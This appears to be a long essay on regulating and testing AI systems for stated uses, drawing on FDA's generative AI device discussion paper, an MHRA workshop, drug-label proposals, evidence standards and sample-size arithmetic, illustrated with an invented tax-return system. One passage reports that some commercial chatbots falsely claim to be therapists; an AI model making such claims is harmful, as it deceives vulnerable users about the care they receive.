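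Formal policy may be a long way off. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance documents came years later.

The paper's framework for assessing risk along two axes helps with writing a statement of what an AI system may be used for. Much of the rest covers testing, monitoring and whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

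One axis is what the software does. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

1. Information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
2. Information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. Action under the supervision of a health professional.
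4. Fully autonomous action.

The actions in the last two positions include assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders.

The other axis is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. Advice alone can also rank high. Among the other FDA examples in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, ranks high.

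*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The comparison works as long as the probability of harm is not confused with the probability of error. A more independent system's mistakes are more likely to reach a patient, because fewer people have a chance to catch them, but the system does not necessarily make more mistakes. Neither axis includes the error rate, so it must be measured separately.

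FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can begin with general information and end with instructions, so FDA is considering how to assess realistic conversations from start to finish.

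FDA is also considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for professionals, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that FDA's paper raises a similar question about general practitioners who use a tool in a specialist's field. Laboratory tests and measurements don't tell anyone what to do, but they could also rank as higher risk because the user often can't check them.

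Tax software fits on the same scale. Explaining a deduction to a client provides information, and telling the client to claim it directs an action. Preparing a whole return for signature also directs an action, since the client makes the final decision. But clients usually pay for a return because they can't prepare it themselves, and most will probably sign what they get, so in practice the system is close to autonomous. The consequences are moderate, because a wrong return can cost money and lead to penalties, but the client can usually correct it later.

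The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports using two axes but doubts that people could apply them consistently. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that the line between directing and not directing an action is far from obvious, and asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also warns that sharp category lines would encourage companies to design products around the lines instead of around the risks. Covington notes that FDA's framework doesn't specify what evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to device classes I, II and III.

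The Chamber's complaint about the categories is fair, even though its members would benefit from lighter rules. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether a firm suggestion directs an action. It would help to look at the path from an output to a clinical action, as the Chamber also proposes, including who reviews the output and their qualifications. A permitted-use statement can describe that path in a sentence or two. For a tax system, for example, "The client sees the return, and nobody else checks it before filing" is more informative than "action-directing".

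### How products outgrow their stated purpose

A company can write a narrow statement of what its product is for and still end up with a product that does more than the statement covers. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on this problem on 5 February 2026, where people from industry, the National Health Service, universities and patient groups discussed two products built on language models. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the participants' views and is not the agency's policy.

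TORTUS transcribes medical consultations, picks out the clinically relevant information and turns it into notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a class I device, the lowest British risk class. It would probably have to move to a higher class if it began to support diagnosis, but it is hard to tell when that happens. Selecting which of a patient's remarks are clinically relevant already involves a small medical judgment, and a doctor who reads only the notes may never learn what the software left out.

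The participants also described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians who find TORTUS accurate may stop checking its notes. The human check can then weaken even if the software doesn't change. A statement that only requires a clinician to review each note would still be in force, although the review had become a formality. It would be better to require something the company can verify, such as the clinician confirming each allergy and dose separately.

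The other product, Nu, is an AI health coach from the digital healthcare provider Numan, which presents it as a wellness tool, not a medical device. Numan planned to have it explain customers' blood test results. Participants felt that Nu would come close to being a medical device once it interpreted a person's medical data, or once Numan claimed that it could manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They found the existing rules unclear about whether telling someone they are anaemic, rather than low in iron, is a diagnosis. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinarily lifestyle advice, but it might be medical advice for someone taking an obesity drug.

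Participants did not think a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" would keep either kind of product within its purpose. They thought regulators should look at what the product does and what risks it poses. A language model responds to whatever the user types, and the maker's intentions don't always determine the answer. If somebody asks Nu whether a blood result explains their tiredness, a notice at the bottom of the screen does not prevent the model from answering.

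The participants were more lenient than FDA about wording, though. They thought "You have this disease" would suggest a medical device but "You may have this disease" would not. FDA's discussion paper gives less weight to such hedges, which seems right, because a worried person may act the same way on either sentence and a company could otherwise escape regulation by changing a verb.

The participants preferred technical restrictions. A maker can confine responses to a set list of uses, disable diagnostic answers in a tool that isn't meant for clinical work, or send the user to a professional when certain symptoms come up. But the participants also recognized that people who can't get an answer from a restricted product may go to a general chatbot without such restrictions. They recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, which would solve the problem if the developers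 agreed.

A tax company would face the same difficulty. If its system refuses a client who sold shares last year, the client may finish the return with a chatbot, or leave the sale out. The exclusion will work better if the system passes the client to a human preparer with everything the client has already entered.

### Labels for health AI

Known failures should be described in more detail than a general warning that AI makes mistakes. In *Using labels to limit AI misuse in health*, Nsoesie and Ghassemi (2024) proposed that healthcare AI products carry labels modelled on those of prescription drugs. The label headings would include approved and unapproved usage, warnings, potential side effects, use in specific populations, completed studies and the algorithm's "ingredients".

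Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, said in an MIT News *3 Questions* interview that a label should make clear the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. Medical practice was unusual during the Covid-19 pandemic, so it matters whether the training data come from that period. A model also tends to perform worse at a hospital if it was trained elsewhere.

For generative models, which can do many tasks, she puts more weight on listing approved and unapproved uses. Her example is a model that reads a patient's notes and suggests billing codes. Its developer might find and disclose that it tends to overbill for some conditions and miss others. A hospital could then check those codes more carefully. But the hospital should not use the model to decide which patients see a specialist, even though the model would readily produce an answer.

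Nsoesie and Ghassemi argue that a label "challenges adopters to consider how their use deviates from the prescribed uses". That is plausible for a hospital, which has staff to read the label and can be sued for ignoring it, but much less so for a person doing their taxes. In a consumer product, each known failure should lead to a change in the product. If the system sometimes misreads photographs of tax forms, it should ask the user to confirm the figures, because a warning in the terms of service would protect the company more than the user.

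Ghassemi proposes that developers and the organisations that deploy a model write the first version of the label, and that someone else validate the claims before the model is used. For healthcare, she suggests that federal health agencies could be involved.

### Models with no single use

Writing down the permitted uses of a general-purpose model may seem hopeless, because the same model can write a poem, debug a program and explain a blood test. A list of everything it may do could never be complete, and most entries would have no evidence to support them.

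The statement should be written for the deployed configuration, not for the model. FDA's discussion paper takes this approach to testing. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency would evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed". FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, which device makers could then cite in their applications. Hall Render stresses that submitting this information would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

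A diabetes app, a billing tool and a tax preparer could therefore all use the same model, each with its own statement. Similarly, drug companies sometimes sell one molecule as separate products with separate labels. The approach works because each product narrows what the model does. The tax preparer, for example, has tax instructions, a tax calculator and a rule for turning people away, and a tester can examine all of them together.

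An open chatbot's configuration is almost as general as the model, so moving the statement from the model to the configuration achieves very little. People also use chatbots for serious purposes whether or not the developer intended it. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models reported using one for mental health. An academic told an FDA advisory committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. These chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's remit.

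A developer could still write statements for particular tasks inside a chatbot and apply the matching restrictions whenever the model recognised one of those tasks. That would work reasonably well when someone uploads a pile of forms and asks for a tax return, but badly when someone asks about a form one box at a time and has a complete return after forty questions. The second user never asked the chatbot to prepare a return, so it is hard to decide when the restrictions should have begun. For conversations like that, a usage policy that lists prohibited and conditional uses may be the best a developer can do.

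Configurations can also change without the product's maker doing anything, because many companies rent a model from another developer, who may update it. The tax company might test its product in January and be selling something different in March. Hall Render advises companies to negotiate control over model versions and notice of updates. Without both, a company can't honestly name a configuration in its statement, because it doesn't know which one its customers are using.

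### A statement for the tax-return system

The statement below is for the invented tax system, whose known failures are also invented. The phrases in italics set most of the limits on the system's use.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | Prepare a US federal income tax return for 2026 for a single person who takes the standard deduction and whose *only income is wages on an employer's Form W-2 and interest on a bank's Form 1099-INT* |
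| Users | Adults who are preparing *their own return*, in English, with no knowledge of tax |
| People affected | The client. *Nobody else's tax depends on the return* |
| Degree of autonomy | The system completes the return and explains each entry. It *files only after the client approves* that return |
| Required human role | No qualified reviewer. *The client confirms facts, not tax law*: how many jobs they had, which accounts they hold, and whether every form is there |
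| Exclusions | Dependants, self-employment, rent, sales of shares or cryptocurrency, foreign income, state returns, and any tax credit the client might be able to claim. On finding one of these, the system *stops and passes the case to a qualified preparer* |
| Known failures | It can miss income if the client forgets a form. It sometimes misreads photographs, so *the client must confirm every figure taken from one* |
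| Deployed configuration | The model, instructions, form reader, tax calculator and handover rule, each with its version number, *as the company tested them together*. Changing any of them ends the permission unless an agreed plan covers the change |
| Expiry date | *15 October 2027*, or earlier if Congress changes the rules for 2026 returns |

The task clause replaces "simple" with a list of forms. The software can check a return against the list before it starts, and a tester can use the list to collect suitable returns. The list also excludes the landlord without anyone having to judge how complicated a landlord's affairs are.

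The clause on the human role is meant to stop the company from asking the client to tick a box confirming that the return is correct and then calling this human review. A client who knows nothing about tax can't review a tax return. They do know how many jobs they had, so under the statement the company relies on them for that and on the system for tax law.

The exclusions are harder to apply than they look, particularly the one about tax credits. The system has to notice that a client might qualify for a credit before it can pass the client on. If it doesn't notice, the client overpays and will probably never find out. If it is too cautious, it will send nearly everyone to a human preparer and the product will be pointless. FDA's paper raises the same problem about software that decides when patients need urgent care, where both too many and too few referrals do harm. The tax company therefore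 has to test the handover rule on clients who should be passed on as well as on those who shouldn't, even though the first group is outside the permitted task.

The expiry date follows the tax calendar. Mid-October is the usual filing deadline for people with an extension, and by the next season the tax rules and probably the model will be different. A system whose task has no such calendar would need an arbitrary date, perhaps a year after testing.

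Anthropic's review rule also gave the client someone who was responsible for the return, and none of the nine parts replaces that person. The company would have to provide a replacement separately, for instance by promising to pay any penalties and interest that its errors cause.

The statement also contains no evidence that the system is good enough. Lenz complains that the FDA's paper never explains how the maker of a generative device should arrive at the standards its product has to meet, and suggests that this question should come first. The tax company has an easier task than most, because a return based on two kinds of form usually has a right answer, so the company can define an error before deciding how many are acceptable.

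## How much evidence a use should need

Suppose the tax company tests its system on 100 returns and finds no mistakes. A system that gets 3% of returns wrong would still get that result about one time in twenty. Used for 100,000 clients, that system would produce about 3,000 wrong returns. Before choosing how many returns to test, the company has to decide what it wants to show and how sure it needs to be.

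The FDA has one standard of evidence for drugs, another for high-risk devices and a third for devices that resemble older ones. The same AI tax system would face a very different test under each.

### Three standards for drugs and devices

Drugs have to meet the strictest standard, *substantial evidence*. Congress defines it as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug will have the effect its label describes. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for drug companies, explains that a control group lets researchers separate the drug's effect from other influences. Patients sometimes get better on their own or because they expect to, and doctors who hope a drug works may see improvement that isn't there.

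For decades FDA normally expected two such trials. In February 2026 its commissioner, Martin Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for biological products, announced that the default would now be one trial plus confirmatory evidence. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, acknowledge that a second trial guards against chance results. If a company tests a substance that does nothing, one trial has a 250 in 10,000 chance of wrongly favouring it, while the chance that two trials both do so is 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary think this protection matters less today because developers usually know a lot about how a drug works before the trial begins, so fewer of the drugs they test do nothing.

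FDA's shift to a single pivotal trial for most drugs is a smaller change than it sounds. The law has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, and BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market with a single pivotal trial. The draft guidance that followed in June 2026 leaves the statute unchanged. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), FDA may in practice have to justify asking for a second trial. In Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026), former senior FDA officials expressed concern about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

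The draft guidance makes the statistical point more carefully than the announcement did. How much a positive trial proves depends on how likely the drug was to work beforehand. Suppose 1,000 drugs each get one trial, which passes 90% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. If half of them work, 450 good drugs and about 12 useless ones pass, so roughly 3% of the successes are false. If only one in ten works, 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so 20% of the successes are false. FDA therefore says it may want a stricter threshold than usual when there was little reason to expect success.

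AI developers can easily end up in the second situation because trying another version takes so little effort. Say a company tries 20 sets of instructions for its model, none of them good enough, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The company can experiment as much as it likes, but it should then settle on one configuration and test it once, on cases it has never used.

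For an AI use, substantial evidence would mean a controlled comparison on the exact task in the permitted-use statement, with the analysis planned in advance, and some independent support. A drug can get that support from trials in a closely related disease, and the tax system might get it from a trial on a closely related kind of return.

High-risk devices need *reasonable assurance* of safety and effectiveness. FDA's device regulations require that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks and that a significant portion of the intended patients get a clinically significant result. The regulations accept a wider range of evidence than the drug rules do, including partially controlled studies, studies without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. Isolated case reports and unsupported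 opinions don't count.

That standard suits tax returns rather well. Researchers testing a drug need a control group because patients who recover after taking it might have recovered anyway. Experts can tell whether a tax return is correct without such a comparison, so the company can learn its system's error rate by having them check a few thousand returns. It needs a control group only to find out whether somebody else would have done better.

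Makers of most class II devices have to show only *substantial equivalence* to a device already on the market. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the difference raises no new kinds of safety question and that the product is as safe and effective as the older one. Under a similar rule, an AI company would show that its tax system performs about as well as one already in use for the same returns. A chatbot that only explains tax forms would not qualify as the older product, because explaining a form and preparing a return are different intended uses.

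Approving a new product because it works about as well as an existing one is quick and cheap, but small losses in accuracy can add up. Suppose "about as well" allows an error rate one percentage point higher. If the original product gets 5% of returns wrong and each new product is compared with the last, the fifth new product could get 10% wrong without anyone breaking a rule. Equivalence is a reasonable standard for an AI use if the original product was tested thoroughly and every later product has to match it.

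Covington notes that FDA has not proposed a special standard for generative AI. The agency would ask for more evidence for riskier uses, judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. By that logic, a system that starts clot-dissolving drugs on its own should need something close to substantial evidence, including a controlled trial. The AI tax system can do more damage than a spelling checker, but its mistakes are mostly correctable, so a large, well-documented test on real returns seems about right.

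### Benchmarking

FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 suggests treating generative AI devices in a similar way to new doctors, since nobody can test every question a user might type. Medical boards set examinations rather than testing a doctor on every patient the doctor might meet, and the new doctor then practises under supervision. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) compares the proposal to testing medical students.

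In the examination stage, called *device benchmarking*, testers run many prepared cases through the finished product, away from real patients. Innolitics lists ten elements the tests could cover, and FDA would choose among them according to the device's purpose and risk. The right-hand column of the table adapts each element to the invented tax system.

| Element | What testers would look for | Tax counterpart |
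|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Referring urgent cases in time, without referring everybody | Passing on a client who sold shares, but not one who only opened a savings account |
| Staying within scope | Resisting trickery, emotional pressure and gradual drift, without refusing legitimate requests | Declining to add rental income when the client insists |
| Calibration and deferral | Avoiding false confidence on contested or outdated information | Admitting that a photographed form is illegible |
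| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions | Applying the rules for 2026, not 2025 |
| Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, and not settling on an answer too early | Asking whether the client had a second job |
| Quantitative analysis | Correct doses and unit conversions, and noticing implausible values | Noticing a misplaced decimal point in someone's wages |
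| Communication | Clear language, without coercion or encouragement to trust the device blindly | Explaining an entry well enough for the client to spot a wrong fact |
| Robustness | Consistent results when testers repeat, rephrase or reorder a case | Calculating the same tax whichever form the client uploads first |
| Performance in subgroups | Similar results across demographic groups, dialects and levels of literacy | Working equally well for people who write in poor English |
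| Agentic competence | Safe planning, noticing when a tool fails, and stopping for a person before irreversible steps | Never filing before the client approves |

Averaging these scores would be a mistake. A tax system that scored 100% on nine elements and 50% on passing clients to a human preparer would average 95%, yet half the clients it should have passed on would get a return it wasn't fit to prepare.

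The FDA paper also proposes that the maker set the test methods and pass marks in advance, and that the people who grade the answers be independent of both the maker and the developer of the underlying model. Public benchmarks have known weaknesses. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, the best models may all score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them, and the cases may not resemble the patients the device will be used on. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could maintain the test sets and run part of the assessment. An outside body could keep its questions secret, which would keep them out of the training data better than a promise from the developer would.

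### Five ways to confirm the results

Benchmarks can miss problems that come from the user, the workplace or the particular patients. FDA therefore suggests *clinical confirmation* as a second stage, and the paper describes five forms of it, from the least demanding to the most:

- *Retrospective evaluation* runs the device on information from past patients. Researchers can get through thousands of cases quickly, and they often know how each one turned out. But the records contain only what somebody thought to ask or measure at the time, so they are a poor test of whether the device asks good questions. Last year's tax files have the same defect, because a preparer has already chased up the missing forms.
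- *Shadow deployment* runs the device on live cases while keeping its output out of patients' care. It shows whether the device copes with incomplete, badly photographed and otherwise messy information as it arrives. It can't show how people respond to the output, since nobody acts on it.
- *Standardised patient interactions* use trained actors. Testers know the right answer, can repeat the same case many times and can watch a whole conversation. An actor has learned the symptoms from a script, though, while a frightened patient may forget the important one.
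- *Clinician adjudication* has experts judge the device's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing whether it came from a person or a machine. It works for open-ended advice that has no single right answer. It measures what experts think of the advice, and they may share a mistaken belief or overlook how a layperson would read it.
- *A prospective study* follows real users from the start and may assign them at random to use the device or not. This is the best of the five for finding out whether people end up better off. It is also slow and expensive, it is usually too small to detect rare harms, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive.

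FDA would not require a prospective study of every device. Lenz, who advises device companies, considers all five methods reasonable and says they have been used for other kinds of device. She thinks the hard part will be deciding how many cases each study needs, and FDA has asked for advice on that as well.

A company could combine the cheaper methods, since each covers some of the other's gaps. Shadow deployment shows whether the tax system can handle the documents clients send, and tests with actors can show whether it asks about a second job. Neither would reveal that real clients approve returns without reading them.

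### Good scores and poor results

Microsoft's MAI-DxO system coordinates AI models so that they work like a panel of doctors, proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and challenging each other. In a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, the system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

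This is a much better test than a multiple-choice exam because MAI-DxO had to work out what to ask, whereas a multiple-choice exam gives the candidate all the relevant facts and a short list of answers. Microsoft's own King and Nori (2025) argue in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that multiple-choice tests make AI systems look more competent than they are.

Microsoft's diagnostic system was tested in a simulation, where the answers came from a written case record. A real patient may get confused, leave out an embarrassing symptom or ignore the advice. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should help to answer that.

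Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested what happens when the public uses chatbots for medical advice, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever source they normally would, such as a search engine.

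When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

The knowledge got lost in the conversation because people often left out important details and didn't always include the right condition in their answer when a model mentioned it. Bean and colleagues also found that two cheaper tests, medical exam questions and conversations in which another language model played the patient, would not have predicted the problem. Using human actors, as FDA suggests, might work better, but somebody should check before relying on it.

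Newer models have long since overtaken the three in the study and may be better at drawing out missing details, so nobody should treat 34.5% as the success rate of people using chatbots today. But the study does show that a model's score and its users' results can be 60 points apart. A developer who wants to claim that the gap has closed has to test the model with users.

The tax company could make the same mistake. If it tests the system only on complete sets of forms, it won't learn how often the system prepares a correct return when clients forget something, such as a savings account they opened in March. At least part of the test needs real people with their own paperwork, and an expert who later finds out what they left out.

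### What to compare the system with

An 83% success rate would be excellent if the alternative succeeded 36% of the time, but alarming if the alternative succeeded 95% of the time. The comparator matters as much as the score, and researchers can change the comparator a great deal without changing the system.

In the first version of Microsoft's study comparing AI with doctors, from 2025, 21 American and British generalists diagnosed 19.9% of the cases, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. They worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that doctors in the 2026 study scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, an increase of more than half. Hospitals would also normally give cases this hard to specialists or a team, and the study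 included neither. The comparison is therefore quite informative for a patient whose only choice is a generalist working alone, but much less so for a patient at a large teaching hospital.

The FDA's paper offers two comparators for open-ended advice, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". The panel is a much higher standard. Half of all clinicians do better than the median one, so a device could match the median and still be a poor substitute for a good doctor.

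People can also perform surprisingly badly, even at work they are paid to do. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published the results of 19 visits to commercial tax preparers by investigators posing as ordinary taxpayers. Seventeen of the 19 calculated the wrong refund, with errors from $52 too little to $3,718 too much. Twelve left out income that did not appear on a wage form, such as cash tips. In three of the ten visits where the question arose, the preparer claimed a tax credit for a child who didn't qualify.

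Nineteen visits are too few to estimate a national error rate, and the investigators chose situations where preparers might make mistakes. Most of those situations would also fall outside the invented system's permitted use, which excludes dependants and tax credits. Preparers presumably do much better on returns with only wages and bank interest. The company therefore can't use the figure of 17 out of 19 as its human baseline, and would have to pay preparers to complete the same simple returns as its system.

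The office's results also show why beating a professional isn't enough. In draft guidance, the FDA warns drug companies about *non-inferiority trials*, which aim to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If the two perform alike, both may work, or neither may. An AI tax system that did about as well as preparers who get most refunds wrong would pass a non-inferiority test but still be unreliable. The company should therefore have to meet a fixed limit on serious errors as well as match the professionals.

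Anyone who wants to lift Anthropic's review rule should compare the system alone with the system plus its reviewer. Suppose preparers working alone get 5% of tax returns wrong, the system alone gets 4% wrong, and a reviewer who catches half of the system's mistakes brings its rate down to 2%. The system alone makes fewer errors than the preparers, but dropping the review would still double the number of wrong returns.

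Suppose the reviewer trusts the system and catches only one mistake in ten. The error rate with review is then 3.6%, so dropping review would change little for clients except to save them the reviewer's fee. The case for lifting the limit depends heavily on how carefully people review, and a policy that merely requires review doesn't show how carefully they do it.

Reviewers defer to software even when they are good at the job. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from about 82% to about 45%.

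Professionals can also make too little use of a good system. In a randomised trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for doctors with their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with usual resources. A professional working with a system doesn't reliably do as well as the better of the two would alone, so the combination needs its own test.

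The tax company could measure its reviewers fairly cheaply by planting mistakes in some returns and counting how many the reviewers find. It should do this during ordinary work, because people who know they are being tested will look harder.

A product can also be compared with whatever the client would do without it. Somebody who can't afford a preparer may do their own return or ask a general chatbot. Bean and colleagues used this kind of control group. It is the right one for judging whether a product helps the people who use it, but a weak basis for telling clients that they no longer need a professional.

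### How many cases

The easiest calculation is for a limit on serious errors. Suppose the tax company defines a serious error as one that costs the client more than $500 or leads to a penalty, and wants to be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than 1 return in 1,000. It needs to check about 3,000 returns and find no serious errors. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none in 3,000 independent returns would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%.

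Statisticians call the shortcut the *rule of three*. After a run of cases with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the highest plausible error rate. For the 100 returns at the start of this section, that is 3%.

One serious error raises the number of returns needed to about 4,740, and two raise it to about 6,300. The company should choose its sample size and the number of errors it will tolerate before it starts. If it plans for 3,000 returns, finds an error and then keeps testing until the figures look good enough, it gives a bad system extra chances to pass. Fixing the cause of the error creates a new configuration, so the count starts again unless there is a good argument that the earlier results still apply.

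All of this assumes that the errors are independent, and with software they often aren't. If the system misreads one payroll provider's wage form, it will probably misread it for everyone whose employer uses that provider. Suppose the returns come in groups of 30 from the same employer, with a fairly weak correlation of 0.1 between results within a group. The standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.9, so the company's 3,000 returns count as only about 770 independent ones. With no errors among them, the company can claim an error rate below roughly 1 in 260. To support its original claim of 1 in 1,000, it would need about 11,700 returns, or returns from many more employers.

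Comparisons with people need larger samples when the aim is to show that two error rates are close. Suppose preparers get 5% of simple returns wrong, and the company wants to show that its system is at most one percentage point worse. It accepts a 2.5% chance of passing a system that is really a full point worse, and wants a 90% chance of passing one that is exactly as good as the preparers. Those choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 1.28 in the standard formula:

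(1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 10,000

The company would need about 10,000 returns from its system and another 10,000 from preparers. The margin affects these numbers most because the formula squares it.

| What the company wants to show | Assumption | Returns needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 serious error in 1,000 | None found | About 3,000 |
| Fewer than 1 serious error in 1,000 | One found | About 4,740 |
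| Fewer than 1 serious error in 1,000 | None found, but returns in groups of 30 with correlation 0.1 | About 11,700 |
| At most 1 point worse than preparers who get 5% wrong | The system also gets 5% wrong | About 10,000 in each arm |
| At most 2 points worse than the same preparers | The system also gets 5% wrong | About 2,500 in each arm |
| At most 1 point worse than the same preparers | The system gets only 3% wrong | About 900 in each arm |

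The last row is encouraging for developers because a system that is clearly better than the professionals needs fewer than a tenth as many cases to prove that it isn't worse. A company that needs 10,000 returns per arm is seeking permission for a system that is barely good enough, and it seems fair to require more evidence for that.

The handover rule needs its own sample, because none of the 3,000 simple returns tests it. If the system missed none of about 300 clients it should hand over, that would show, by the rule of three, that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 such clients. If the company wants the same assurance for shares, rent and foreign income separately, it needs about 300 clients with each.

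Somebody also has to check all these returns. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this sort of testing, suggests that experts could mark 1,000 reports out of 10,000 and that an AI judge trained on those could mark the rest. This would save expert work, and FDA's paper leaves room for an AI judge that is independent of the maker and the model developer. The calculation must include the judge's own mistakes. If it catches only 80% of serious errors, a clean run of 3,000 returns counts as only 2,400, and the company needs about 3,750 to make up for this. A worse problem arises if the judge and the tax system are wrong about a rule in the same way, because the judge will then approve that error every time. Experts should check a random sample of the returns the judge passed as well as the ones it flagged.

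A second calculation can usually show whether an AI has prepared a simple tax return correctly. Checking medical advice often requires several specialists to read a long conversation and agree on whether the advice was safe, which is one reason the FDA is unsure how large studies of generative AI devices should be.

Even the largest sample in the table isn't expensive by the standards of drug approval. If preparers charge $100 for a simple return, 10,000 returns cost $1 million. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a single pivotal drug trial at $30 million to $150 million.

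## Use outside the stated purpose

The tax company can't learn how its system handles a landlord's return by testing it on simple returns, however many it tests. Landlords will try to use the system anyway, some for good reasons. They may be unable to afford a preparer, or the system may be good at rental income even though nobody has tested it. The company has to decide what to do about these landlords.

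Doctors face a similar decision when they consider prescribing a drug off-label. American law mostly leaves the choice to them and restricts what the drug's maker may say. AI developers can borrow parts of this arrangement, but it depends heavily on the doctor, and many AI systems have nobody in a comparable role.

### Why doctors prescribe off-label

Doctors often know of good uses for a drug that its label doesn't list. Researchers keep publishing trials after a drug is on sale, but a new use is added to the label only if the company applies for it. Lopez-Martinez notes that applying takes time and money, and the extra sales may not justify it. Makers of generic drugs, the cheap copies that appear once a patent expires, have even less reason to apply, because competitors selling the same molecule would benefit too. A well-supported use of an old drug may therefore never appear on its label.

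Some patients have no approved option. According to FDA's 2025 guidance for companies, *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information*, off-label prescribing may be most common for diseases with no proven treatment and for patients who have tried every approved treatment. McGill University's *Beware off-label prescription drug use* gives the example of a drug that regulators approved for one type and stage of cancer but that turns out to suit another.

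Courts accept off-label prescribing. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit quoted the Supreme Court's description of off-label use as an "accepted and necessary corollary" of regulating drugs without interfering in medicine. The FDA has acknowledged that an off-label treatment may be the recognised standard of care, so a doctor who never prescribed off-label would sometimes give patients worse treatment.

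### How often it happens and how well it works

The freedom to prescribe off-label also covers prescriptions with very little scientific support. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used nationally representative data from 2001 on what American doctors prescribed and for which diagnoses. For 160 common drugs, it sorted each combination of drug and diagnosis into one of three groups: approved by the FDA, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or no support.

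About 21% of uses of these drugs were off-label, an estimated 150 million in the year, and 73% of those had little or no support. Off-label uses with little or no support therefore made up roughly 15% of all uses.

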